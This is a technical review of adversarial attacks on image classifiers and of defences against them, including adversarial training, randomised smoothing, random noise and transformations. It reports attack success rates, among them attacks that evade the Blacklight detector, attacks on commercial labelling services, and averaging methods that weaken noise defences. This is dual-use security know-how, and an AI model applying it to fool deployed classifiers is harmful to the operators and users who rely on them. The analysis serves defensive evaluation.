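The most relevant recent test is in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They developed DPAttack, a hard-label attack that needs far fewer queries than its predecessors, and tested two versions of it alongside several existing hard-label attacks, using 200 images per test. The table gives attack success rates with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

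| Target model | Training | Best existing attack | DPAttack, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 97.0% | 97.0% and 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial | 20.5% | 21.0% and 22.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 93.5% | 95.5% and 97.5% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 45.0% | 48.5% and 50.5% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters on CIFAR-10 and by about half on ImageNet. The comparison isn't exact, since the standard and adversarially trained models have different architectures. Liu and colleagues identify the CIFAR-10 model only as a WideResNet from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust models. They don't state the perturbation budget it was trained for, so it is unclear whether the attack stayed within it.

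The ImageNet figures understate the defence. That model's developers trained it for changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, but the attack in the table used an ε of 0.05, which is nearly 13 steps. An appendix to the paper gives results for the same model at four budgets:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Steps on the 0-to-255 scale | Best existing attack | DPAttack, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 26.0% | 27.0% and 28.0% |
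| 0.05 | 12.8 | 45.0% | 48.5% and 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 73.0% | 73.0% and 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 85.5% | 86.5% and 87.0% |

When ε is just below the trained budget, the best attack succeeds on 28% of images. Protection weakens steadily as ε grows, and little remains at about three times the trained budget. An operator who reads that a model is "robust" therefore needs to know the budget it was trained for. The detector tests by Feng and colleagues, and most of those by Ali and colleagues, allowed changes of 0.05 or more, so a model trained for 8/255 (about 0.03) would face attacks outside its budget under the same conditions.

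More queries hardly helped against the trained ImageNet model, which is also consistent with a ceiling on the attack's success rate. At 0.05, one version of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images with both 500 and 1,000 queries. Against the standard ResNet-50, its success rate rose from 90.0% with 500 queries to 95.5% with 1,000 and 100% with 5,000. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the trained model beyond 1,000 queries, so its success rate there may still rise.

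The successful attacks on the trained model were also fairly quick. Half of them took no more than 73 queries for one version and 90 for the other, compared with 44 and 36 on the standard ResNet-50. The attack tended to work early or not at all, whereas we would expect many successes close to the query limit if the defence only slowed the attacker down.

With 200 images per test, the 50.5% figure could be off by about seven percentage points, and the 22.5% figure by about six. The differences between DPAttack and the best existing attack on adversarially trained models are well within that range. The differences are much larger on standard models with tight query limits. At 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images against the standard ResNet-50, compared with 22.5% for the best existing attack.

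### The missing test with a detector

Liu and colleagues also ran DPAttack against Blacklight and made a variant that Blacklight never flagged. They count an attack as detected, and as a failure, if the detector flags any of its queries. With a limit of 100 queries, the two versions of this variant succeeded on 41% and 43% of images against a standard ViT-B-32, a transformer classifier. Blacklight detected one of the competing attacks 95% of the time and the others every time.

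Blacklight detected the two versions of the unmodified attack on 78% and 76.5% of images, but they still succeeded on 22% and 24.5%. When Blacklight caught an attack, its first flag came after 16 to 20 queries on average, while half of the successful attacks finished within 10 queries for one version and 17 for the other. An attack this short can finish before a detector has received enough queries to flag it, even without any attempt at evasion.

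Adversarial training is a strong fallback defence in Liu and colleagues' paper, but they never ran the undetected variant on an adversarially trained model. Their Blacklight tests used the ViT-B-32 and, in a comparison with another attack, a standard ResNet-18. Their results on adversarially trained models come from ordinary attacks with no detector in place.

Evading Blacklight cannot create adversarial examples that the trained model doesn't have, so within the same budget the variant should have the same ceiling on its success rate as the original attack. It may well do worse, because it also has to avoid the detector. These tests checked neither point, and the ceiling doesn't determine how close the variant would get to it within 100 queries.

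In the comparison on the ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with no detections, using an average of 16 queries. But it made much larger changes to the images, averaging 31.3 in the ℓ2 norm. Changing every colour value in an ImageNet picture by the full 0.05 gives an ℓ2 change of only about 19. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on this model against two defences based on random noise, with average changes of 28 to 29. These figures are weak evidence of how the attack would perform within an ordinary budget.

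### Tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues tried DPAttack on four online services that label images. The attacker saw only the top label, and the pictures came from ImageNet. At an ε of 0.05, the results were as follows:

| Service | Best existing attack | DPAttack, two versions | Average queries for DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 90% and 100% | 38 and 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 91% and 100% | 23 and 19 |
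| Tencent | 33% | 67% and 75% | 15 and 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 88% and 90% | 13 and 20 |

At 0.10, both versions succeeded on at least 94% of pictures on every service. At the prices Feng and colleagues cite, 20 queries cost two or three cents.

The tasks differ too much to conclude that the services have weaker defences than the trained WideResNet-50, on which the same attack succeeded about half the time with up to 1,000 queries. A labelling service chooses among many overlapping tags, so its top label might change from "dog" to "puppy" or "pet" more easily than a classifier with 1,000 fixed classes makes a mistake. The tests also don't show which defences, if any, the services were running. They do show that an attacker can change a commercial service's top label with about 20 queries and a change of under 13 steps, which leaves similarity detection little time to respond.

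### Recent black-box attacks against robust models

Djilani and colleagues tested adversarial training more widely, running 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images against two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and the other adversarially. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and an attack succeeded if it changed the model's label. Nine of the attacks were pure transfer attacks. Two more, BASES and TREMBA, prepare perturbations on other models and refine them with queries to the target. The last two use only queries, with Square relying on the target's scores and SignFlip on its labels. No similarity detector was in place, so the results are for ordinary attacks.

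Against the standard model, all but two of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time. LGV, a transfer attack, and TREMBA both reached 90%, and BASES reached 81%. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most successful attack was Square at 16%, while LGV, TREMBA and BASES fell to about 3% to 4%. This model dates from 2020 and had only plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues conclude that even this simple defence is enough against most current black-box attacks at a small budget.

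The next tests used stronger models from RobustBench. The first three models in the following table had plain adversarial training. The other four also had large-scale pre-training, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. The attack columns give success rates at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy on RobustBench | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA |
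|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 25.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 35.0% | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 55.8% | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.2% | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 58.5% | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 59.6% | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

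AutoAttack has full access to the model, so its column is a practical estimate of the ceiling on black-box attack success. Square's success rate was 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's, depending on the model, and SignFlip's was much lower. On these results, adversarial training protects against a black-box attacker considerably better than robust accuracy suggests. That gap may not last, because it depends on how effective current attacks are and how many queries they may send. Hard-label attacks in particular have improved quickly, as DPAttack shows, so the AutoAttack figure is safer for planning.

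Changes that make a model more robust to AutoAttack generally make it more robust to black-box attacks too, but with diminishing returns. Moving from plain adversarial training to the fuller recipe roughly halved the Square attack's success rate. Increasing the model's size from about 88 million parameters to almost 200 million made practically no difference.

One exception in the study shows that a high ranking on RobustBench doesn't guarantee a correspondingly good result against transfer attacks. This model combined a robust model with a standard one to recover some clean accuracy, and it ranked second among those in the study, with a robust accuracy of 58.5%. But several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard model made it more vulnerable, because attackers usually prepare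 transfer attacks on standard models.

Attackers can also prepare their attacks on robust models, which raised success rates against robust targets by a little over six percentage points on average. Among the query-assisted attacks, BASES improved the most in relative terms, from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L, but remained well below the ceiling of 26% set by AutoAttack. Attacks prepared on robust models did 35 points worse on average against a standard target, so this approach hurts attackers who wrongly assume the target is robust.

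When Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation budget fourfold, to 16/255, only Square, SignFlip and TREMBA succeeded more than 20% of the time against plain adversarial training. DPAttack did far more damage at large budgets, although on a different model, so the weakness of most black-box attacks in *RobustBlack* doesn't establish robustness beyond the trained budget.

### Current robust accuracy and the effect of scale

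*VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares robust and standard models and gives ranges for the robust ones. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, at perturbation sizes of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Collection | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of robust models | Clean accuracy of standard reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27% to 64% | 82% to 94% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet | 26% to 64% | 50% to 84% | 93.6% |

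Bartoldson and colleagues exceeded the upper end of the CIFAR-10 range in 2024, reporting 74% robust accuracy and about 94% clean accuracy. The ceiling on attack success for that model is 20/94, or 21%, close to the worked example above. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's 26% success rate against Swin-L suggests a similar ceiling at half the perturbation budget.

In the same work, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of real and synthetic data, and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the computation spent. They found that earlier leading models had used computation inefficiently, and they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. But their curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they consider a large improvement through scale alone impractical.

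Changing the model itself can also improve robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes an addition to the network that strengthens some internal signals and weakens others. The addition consistently improved robust accuracy across several models and training methods, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Such gains raise R by a few points at a time and lower the ceiling by about as much.

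### What adversarial training costs

The main drawback is that robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, the best robust CIFAR-10 models misclassify about 6 in 100 unaltered images, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 for the standard reference model. Part of this gap is due to different architectures, but a substantial gap remains when the robust models are compared with standard models of the same or similar architecture.

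Whether that is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a standard model has 98% clean accuracy and every attack on it succeeds, while an adversarially trained model has 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. If a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, the two models make equally many errors when

0.08 × (1 − a) = 0.70 × a

which gives a = 0.10. Below that level, the standard model makes fewer errors in total. Few services can expect one input in ten to be an attack, so an operator who treats all errors alike should usually prefer the standard model. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point drops to about one input in 900. A photo album and a filter for banned images could reasonably come to different decisions on the same figures.

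The other drawback is the extra computation needed for training. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. With ten rounds of attack per batch, adversarial training needs eleven of each, so training takes roughly eleven times as long on the same hardware. The finished model takes no more computation to run than a standard model of the same size. This is an advantage over defences that process every query several times, although the most robust ImageNet models above are also among the largest.

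### Randomised smoothing

An adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is measured by attacking it, so a better attack may reduce the figure. Certified methods prove robustness instead of measuring it. The best-known one for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established its standard form.

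The operator starts with an ordinary classifier f, usually one trained on noisy pictures. To classify the dog photograph, the operator makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and runs them all through f. The label with the most votes is the answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest

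A small change to the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes cannot shift very much. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives a simpler and slightly more conservative formula, r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

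Suppose σ is 0.25 and "dog" has a probability of at least 0.90. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With a probability of 0.99, it would be 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probability, but it also obscures the dog, so f makes more mistakes and p_A falls.

The operator can only estimate p_A from a finite number of copies and has to use a cautious lower bound. This limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the model classifies all 1,000 copies as "dog" and the operator allows a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on p_A is 0.993 and the radius is 0.62. With 100,000 such copies, the radius is about 0.95. When the vote is too close, the procedure returns no answer.

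The certificate holds however many queries an attacker makes. Even an attacker who knows the model, the noise level and every answer the service has given cannot find an image within the certified radius for which another class is more probable. Random noise without a certificate gives no such guarantee. The proof applies to the exact probabilities, though, and a service that estimates them by voting over a finite number of noisy copies can occasionally return the wrong class.

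Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. True robust accuracy at that radius can be higher than certified accuracy but, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, cannot be lower. Certified accuracy therefore sets an upper limit on attack success. For example, if a smoothed classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy, attacks within that radius can change the winning class on at most a third of the correctly classified inputs.

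Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to a strong standard classifier. Neither network needed retraining, but each vote also required running the diffusion model.

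These percentages are higher than the AutoAttack figures for adversarial training, but they refer to much smaller changes. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker alters all of them equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, which is too small to survive rounding to whole steps. Changing every value by 4 steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 used in most of the detector tests allows a norm of about 19. The certificates cover larger changes if they are confined to a few pixels. But the attacks that have evaded similarity detection spread their changes over the picture under an ℓ∞ limit, and the certified radius is far too small to guarantee anything against them.

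## Random changes to the input

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of a picture, each with strong noise added, and takes a vote over the answers. Another defence needs less computation: it makes one small random change to each incoming picture and runs the model once. This gives no certificate, but it is meant to make the answers to two neighbouring queries differ by chance, so that attackers cannot tell whether their own change to the picture helped. Two papers from 2021 used Gaussian noise for the random change, and later work moved the noise inside the network or replaced it with random crops and rotations.

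### Signal and noise in one comparison

Suppose a score-based attacker tests whether adding a random pattern u to the dog picture x lowers its margin. The attacker queries x + μu and x, where μ is the step size, and compares the two margins. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every colour value of each query. The model therefore receives x + μu + νv₁ and x + νv₂, where u, v₁ and v₂ are independent patterns of standard normal numbers.

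If the margin is roughly linear around x, with gradient g, the difference between the two answers is

μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the effect of the attacker's change, and its standard deviation over random patterns is μ‖g‖. The second term is the effect of the defender's noise. The difference between two independent patterns has twice the variance of one pattern, so this term has a standard deviation of √2 ν‖g‖. The length of the gradient cancels, which leaves

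signal / noise = μ / (ν√2)

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, that the strength of the defence depends on the ratio of the size of the defender's noise (ν) to the size of the attacker's steps (μ). The defender wants the noise to be larger than the steps.

An attacker can respond by averaging over randomness, which papers call expectation over transformation. If the attacker repeats the pair of queries M times and averages the differences, the noise shrinks by a factor of √M and the signal stays the same. The ratio reaches 1 when

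M = 2ν² / μ²

Under the same linear assumption, the chance that a single comparison points the wrong way is (1/π) · arctan(ν√2 / μ). With ν at 0.02, about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the results are as follows:

| Attacker's step μ | Signal/noise for one pair | Chance of the wrong direction | Pairs needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.035 | 48.9% | 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 39.2% | 8 |
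| 0.05 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 1 |

Each pair takes two queries, so testing one pattern takes 1,600 queries at the smallest step and 16 at the middle one. When the step is ten times larger, averaging needs a hundredth as many queries.

A ratio of 1 is a reference point, not a threshold for success. At that ratio, a comparison still gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and an attacker can make progress by choosing correctly only slightly more than half the time. Gradient estimation also averages over many patterns, which cancels some of the noise even without repeated queries.

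The number of pairs needed for a ratio of 1 can also be calculated without assuming linearity. It is 2(s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the margin when the attacker sends the same picture repeatedly and Δ is the improvement the attacker wants to detect. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, measured an average s of 0.04 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of 0.01. With that s, detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take 32 pairs. The same formula applies to random crops or any other random change drawn anew for each query.

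### Where the linear assumption fails

Larger steps help the attacker, as the first formula suggests, but only up to a point, because the margin of a real network curves. When the two pictures are far apart, the difference between their margins is a poor guide to the slope at either one. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. For Bandit, which reuses gradient information from earlier steps, the rate rose from 5.0% to 25.7%.

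Curvature can also make the average of many noisy answers differ from the margin at x, because that average is the mean margin over pictures near x. Byun and colleagues argue that this makes the defence hard to evade. In one of their examples, F(x) = xᵀx, noise raises the average by dν², where d is the number of colour values. This error is about 15 for an ImageNet picture with ν = 0.01, but it is the same at every point, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one average from another.

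Their other example is more relevant to neural networks, many of which use units whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Noise rounds off the corner between the two parts, and the resulting error varies from point to point, so subtraction doesn't remove it.

Even this error may not protect the service much. The attacker has to fool the noisy service that customers use, and averaging measures how that service behaves on average. Qin and colleagues accept this in their analysis, which treats the smoothed margin as the attacker's objective.

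Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages, and they conclude that averaging has a limited effect. Every term that averaging does not remove contains a curvature constant and would vanish if the margin were linear. The theorem supports their conclusion only weakly, because an upper bound on the error does not show that the error must be large.

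### Gaussian noise on the picture

Adding noise to the input takes one line of code and no retraining. Byun and colleagues tested it on 250 ImageNet images with a standard ResNet-50, an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced the average success rate of six attacks, three score-based and three hard-label, from 87.9% to 10.0%. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Noise of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, still reduced the average success rate to 29.5%.

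Qin and colleagues obtained much less favourable results with twice as much noise. They tested attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 5 for SimBA). For each attack, they chose the step size and the number of averaged answers (1, 5 or 10) that worked best. The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the failure rates they report.

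| Attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise 0.02 | CIFAR-10, tuned model, noise 0.05 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, noise 0.02 | ImageNet, tuned model, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.0% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 100% | 75.5% | 57.9% |
| Bandit | 97.0% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 98.0% | 46.4% | 39.7% |
| SimBA | 96.0% | 45.1% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| SignHunter | 97.0% | 77.4% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 68.6% | 65.2% |
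| Square | 98.0% | 88.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 96.6% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 71.2% |

NES and Bandit estimate gradients, while the other three attacks search by trial and error. The model is a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The "tuned" models were trained further on noisy images, so they tolerate more noise.

Much of the gap between the two papers' results probably comes from the attacks they used. Byun and colleagues ran most attacks at their default settings and did not test Square, the most successful attack on the noisy ImageNet model. Square changes whole blocks of pixels by large amounts, so each change affects the margin more than a faint pattern does. Qin and colleagues also found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when ν and μ were both 0.01, and they say this is why earlier work overestimated the effect of small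 noise.

An operator who expects a competent score-based attacker should therefore give more weight to the table. With noise of 0.02, Square still succeeded against the two models about nine times out of ten, and clean accuracy fell by two or three points. Tuning helps much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Part of that gain comes from the extra training itself. On the tuned CIFAR-10 model with no noise added to queries, NES already failed 40.7% of the time, although Square failed only 6.1%.

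More noise can also weaken the defence. When Byun and colleagues raised the noise on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.02, the success rate of the hard-label attack Sign-OPT rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, and clean accuracy fell by three points. The attack probably succeeded more often because the model misclassified more pictures even without an attack, and an attack can benefit from such mistakes.

They also tried varying the noise strength from query to query. With a random strength between zero and 0.01, clean accuracy recovered from 90.6% to as much as 91.2%, close to the noiseless model's 91.3%. In that setting the Sign-OPT attack did slightly worse, but HSJA's success rate rose from 22.7% to 28.5%, so the operator gave up some protection for the extra accuracy.

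### Noise inside the network

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers (its features) to the next. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added fresh Gaussian noise to these hidden features instead of the picture. With g_x for the gradient of the margin with respect to the picture and g_h for its gradient with respect to the noisy layer, the ratio becomes

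signal / noise = μ‖g_x‖ / (ν√2 · ‖g_h‖)

The two gradients no longer cancel, so the operator can look for a layer where noise disturbs the attacker more for the same loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ratio of ‖g_h‖ to ‖g_x‖ grows as a picture moves towards an adversarial example, so under this linear analysis the noise obstructs the attacker more as the attack advances.

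They compared the two kinds of noise at levels that reduced clean accuracy by roughly the same amount. The following table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under the Square attack with 10,000 queries, when the noise lowered clean accuracy by about two to three points.

| Model | Clean accuracy without noise | Robust accuracy, no noise | Noise on the picture | Noise on hidden features |
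|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ViT | 79.2% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 82.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Hidden noise helped more than noise on the picture, but usually by only two to four points. The choice of model mattered far more, with both transformers (ViT and DeiT) well ahead of the older convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of hidden noise was much larger for one model, VGG-19, which had 58.4% robust accuracy with hidden noise and 27.1% with noise on the picture, at the same clean accuracy of 94.9%.

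The best layer for adding noise depends on the network and the attack. In VGG-19, the twelfth layer had the largest gradient of the four that Nguyen and colleagues tried, and adding noise there gave the best protection against Square and NES. Noise in the fifteenth layer worked better against SignHunter, although that layer's gradient was smaller. An operator would have to test several layers against several attacks before choosing one.

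Neither kind of noise holds up well as the perturbation budget grows. SignHunter takes steps as large as the budget allows, so a larger budget also improves its signal. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 with 1,000 queries, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Noise on the picture | Noise on hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 43.2% |
| 0.075 | 5.6% | 19.7% |
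| 0.10 | 1.2% | 7.9% |

### Random resizing, cropping and rotation

Noise changes each colour value independently. A random crop or rotation moves the picture's contents, so the attacker's pattern falls on a different part of the network's input each time. Small movements rarely cause a well-trained classifier to make mistakes, because developers commonly include images altered this way in its training.

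Byun and colleagues tested a defence that enlarges the picture by a random factor and places it at a random position in an empty frame. On a standard ResNet-50, without adversarial training, it lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.3%. The six ImageNet attacks succeeded in 22.5% of cases on average, compared with 87.9% without a defence and 10.0% with noise of 0.01. The noise therefore gave better protection and reduced clean accuracy less, though the attackers made no allowance for randomness.

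*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for this comparison. One of its defences crops each picture at random, keeping at least 80%, and enlarges the crop to the original size. The other rotates the picture by a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The attacker ran the Square attack for 10,000 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and averaged the answers to ten queries at each step, for 100,000 queries in all.

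All of these models had adversarial training, so the results measure what randomness adds to it, not how well cropping or rotation would work alone. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 9.8%. Random noise raised this to 18.1%, rotation to 25.6% and cropping to 27.5%. Noise also lowered clean accuracy the most, by nearly five points, compared with 2.5 for rotation and 1.7 for cropping. On CIFAR-10 the three methods differed by less than a point, with noise and cropping both at 53.5% and rotation at 54.4%.

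The gains came from randomness rather than from the transformations themselves. When Ali and colleagues rotated every CIFAR-10 image by a fixed 10 degrees, robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell from 36.1% to 26.6%. Fixed crops lowered it to about 32%. Random rotations and random crops, tested on the same model with a vote, reached 49.8% and 48.4%.

The vote is important to that design. Ali and colleagues classified each picture by the majority label over 10 or 50 random versions. With a single version per answer, rotation achieved 39.0% on the ResNet-18 and noise 37.4%, hardly better than no randomness. Cropping fell to 26.4%, ten points below the same model without cropping. But on 200 ImageNet pictures, cropping and rotation still helped with a single version.

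Voting over ten random versions of each picture requires ten runs of the model for every customer query. It may also protect a real service less than it did in the test, where the attacker received scores from single random versions and the vote was used only to decide whether the attack had succeeded. If a service returned scores averaged over its ten versions, the attacker would not need to average repeated queries, and 10,000 queries might achieve what took 100,000 in the test. Qin and colleagues object to voting defences for the same reason.

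### What averaging achieves

Nguyen and colleagues ran the clearest test. They gave the attacker the same total number of queries with and without averaging, so an attacker who averaged ten answers per step could take only a tenth as many steps. The table shows robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 after 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Place of the noise | No averaging | Ten answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
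| Square | Picture | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Square | Hidden features | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | Picture | 21.8% | 7.6% |
| SignHunter | Hidden features | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | Picture | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| NES | Hidden features | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Averaging over repeated queries nearly eliminated the protection that picture noise gave against Square, and cut the protection from hidden noise by more than half. It made NES less effective, because NES needs many steps and the repeated queries used up its budget. Robust accuracy measured without averaging can therefore be far too high, and testing with only one kind of attack may not reveal this.

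Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern. With noise of 0.02 and 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised Square's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. The same averaging raised NES's success rate by four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by two on ImageNet. Even with averaging and ten times as many queries, NES succeeded on only 65.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

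The test of NES used a step size of 0.001, for which the formula above gives 800 pairs, so averaging over ten could hardly have made much difference. The small gains are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that averaging has a limited effect. When Qin and colleagues let the attacker choose the step size, NES succeeded 95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with the same amount of noise.

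Byun and colleagues found no such gain with two other score-based attacks on ImageNet. When the attacker averaged ten answers to each query and used a total of 200,000 queries, the success rate of SimBA-DCT went from 10.4% to 11.2%, while Bandit's fell from 16.4% to 9.2%. Both attacks take fairly small steps, which may again explain why ten repeats were too few.

Heavier averaging remains poorly tested. Ali and colleagues let the attacker average 50 answers, using 500,000 queries per picture, and report that noise is considerably more vulnerable to this than cropping or rotation. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, noise gave 58.6% robust accuracy, cropping 62.1% and rotation 63.2%. However, their tests with 10 and 50 answers used different models and vote sizes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extra averaging. They leave averages of more than 500 answers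 to future work.

A determined attacker can afford these attacks. At the prices mentioned earlier, each picture would cost $100 to $150 for 100,000 queries, or $500 to $750 for 500,000. That is far more than the dollar or so that evading Blacklight adds to an attack, and it could deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial examples.

### Hard-label attacks

A hard-label attacker receives no margin for the noise to disturb. The noise works by changing labels near the decision boundary, where such attacks spend most of their queries. Suppose the boundary is flat and a picture lies at an ℓ2 distance a from it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, so the label flips with probability

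P(flip) = Φ(−a/ν)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.01, a picture on the boundary gets either label half the time. At a distance of 0.01 the label flips 16% of the time, and at 0.03 only about 0.1%. Ordinary pictures mostly lie much farther away and keep their labels.

Byun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 2% of ordinary test pictures, but of 19% to 39% of the queries in four hard-label attacks. Many of these attacks find the boundary between two classes by starting with a picture from each and repeatedly halving the distance between them. One wrong label can send that search in the wrong direction.

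The protection was strong when attackers ignored the noise. The following success rates are for ImageNet, with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 5:

| Attack | No defence | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| HSJA | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 15.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with SignFlip on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the image raised the robust accuracy of a VGG-19 from 6.4% to 86.0%, and adding it to the hidden layers raised it to 76.5%. Each defence lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Against most score-based attacks, however, noise in the hidden layers worked better than noise on the image. RayS, another hard-label attack, was more effective against these defences than the score-based attacks were.

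To average over randomness without scores, an attacker can send each picture several times and take the majority label. If a single label is wrong 16% of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 3% of the time. Very close to the boundary, where each label is almost a coin toss, five votes help little. Byun and colleagues tried this with HSJA on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01. Their results, arranged by the total number of queries, give these success rates:

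| Total queries | Single labels | Majority of 5 | Majority of 10 | Majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | | |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | | | 46.6% |

Byun and colleagues emphasise that voting does worse than single labels for the same number of queries. This is true at 10,000 queries, but by 100,000 voting does better. Without votes the attack almost stopped improving, while with 20 votes per picture it was still improving at 200,000. They also found that labels flipped more often when the attacker used more votes, and take this as a sign that voting fails to overcome the noise. A simpler explanation is that voting let the attack get closer to the boundary, where flips are more common.

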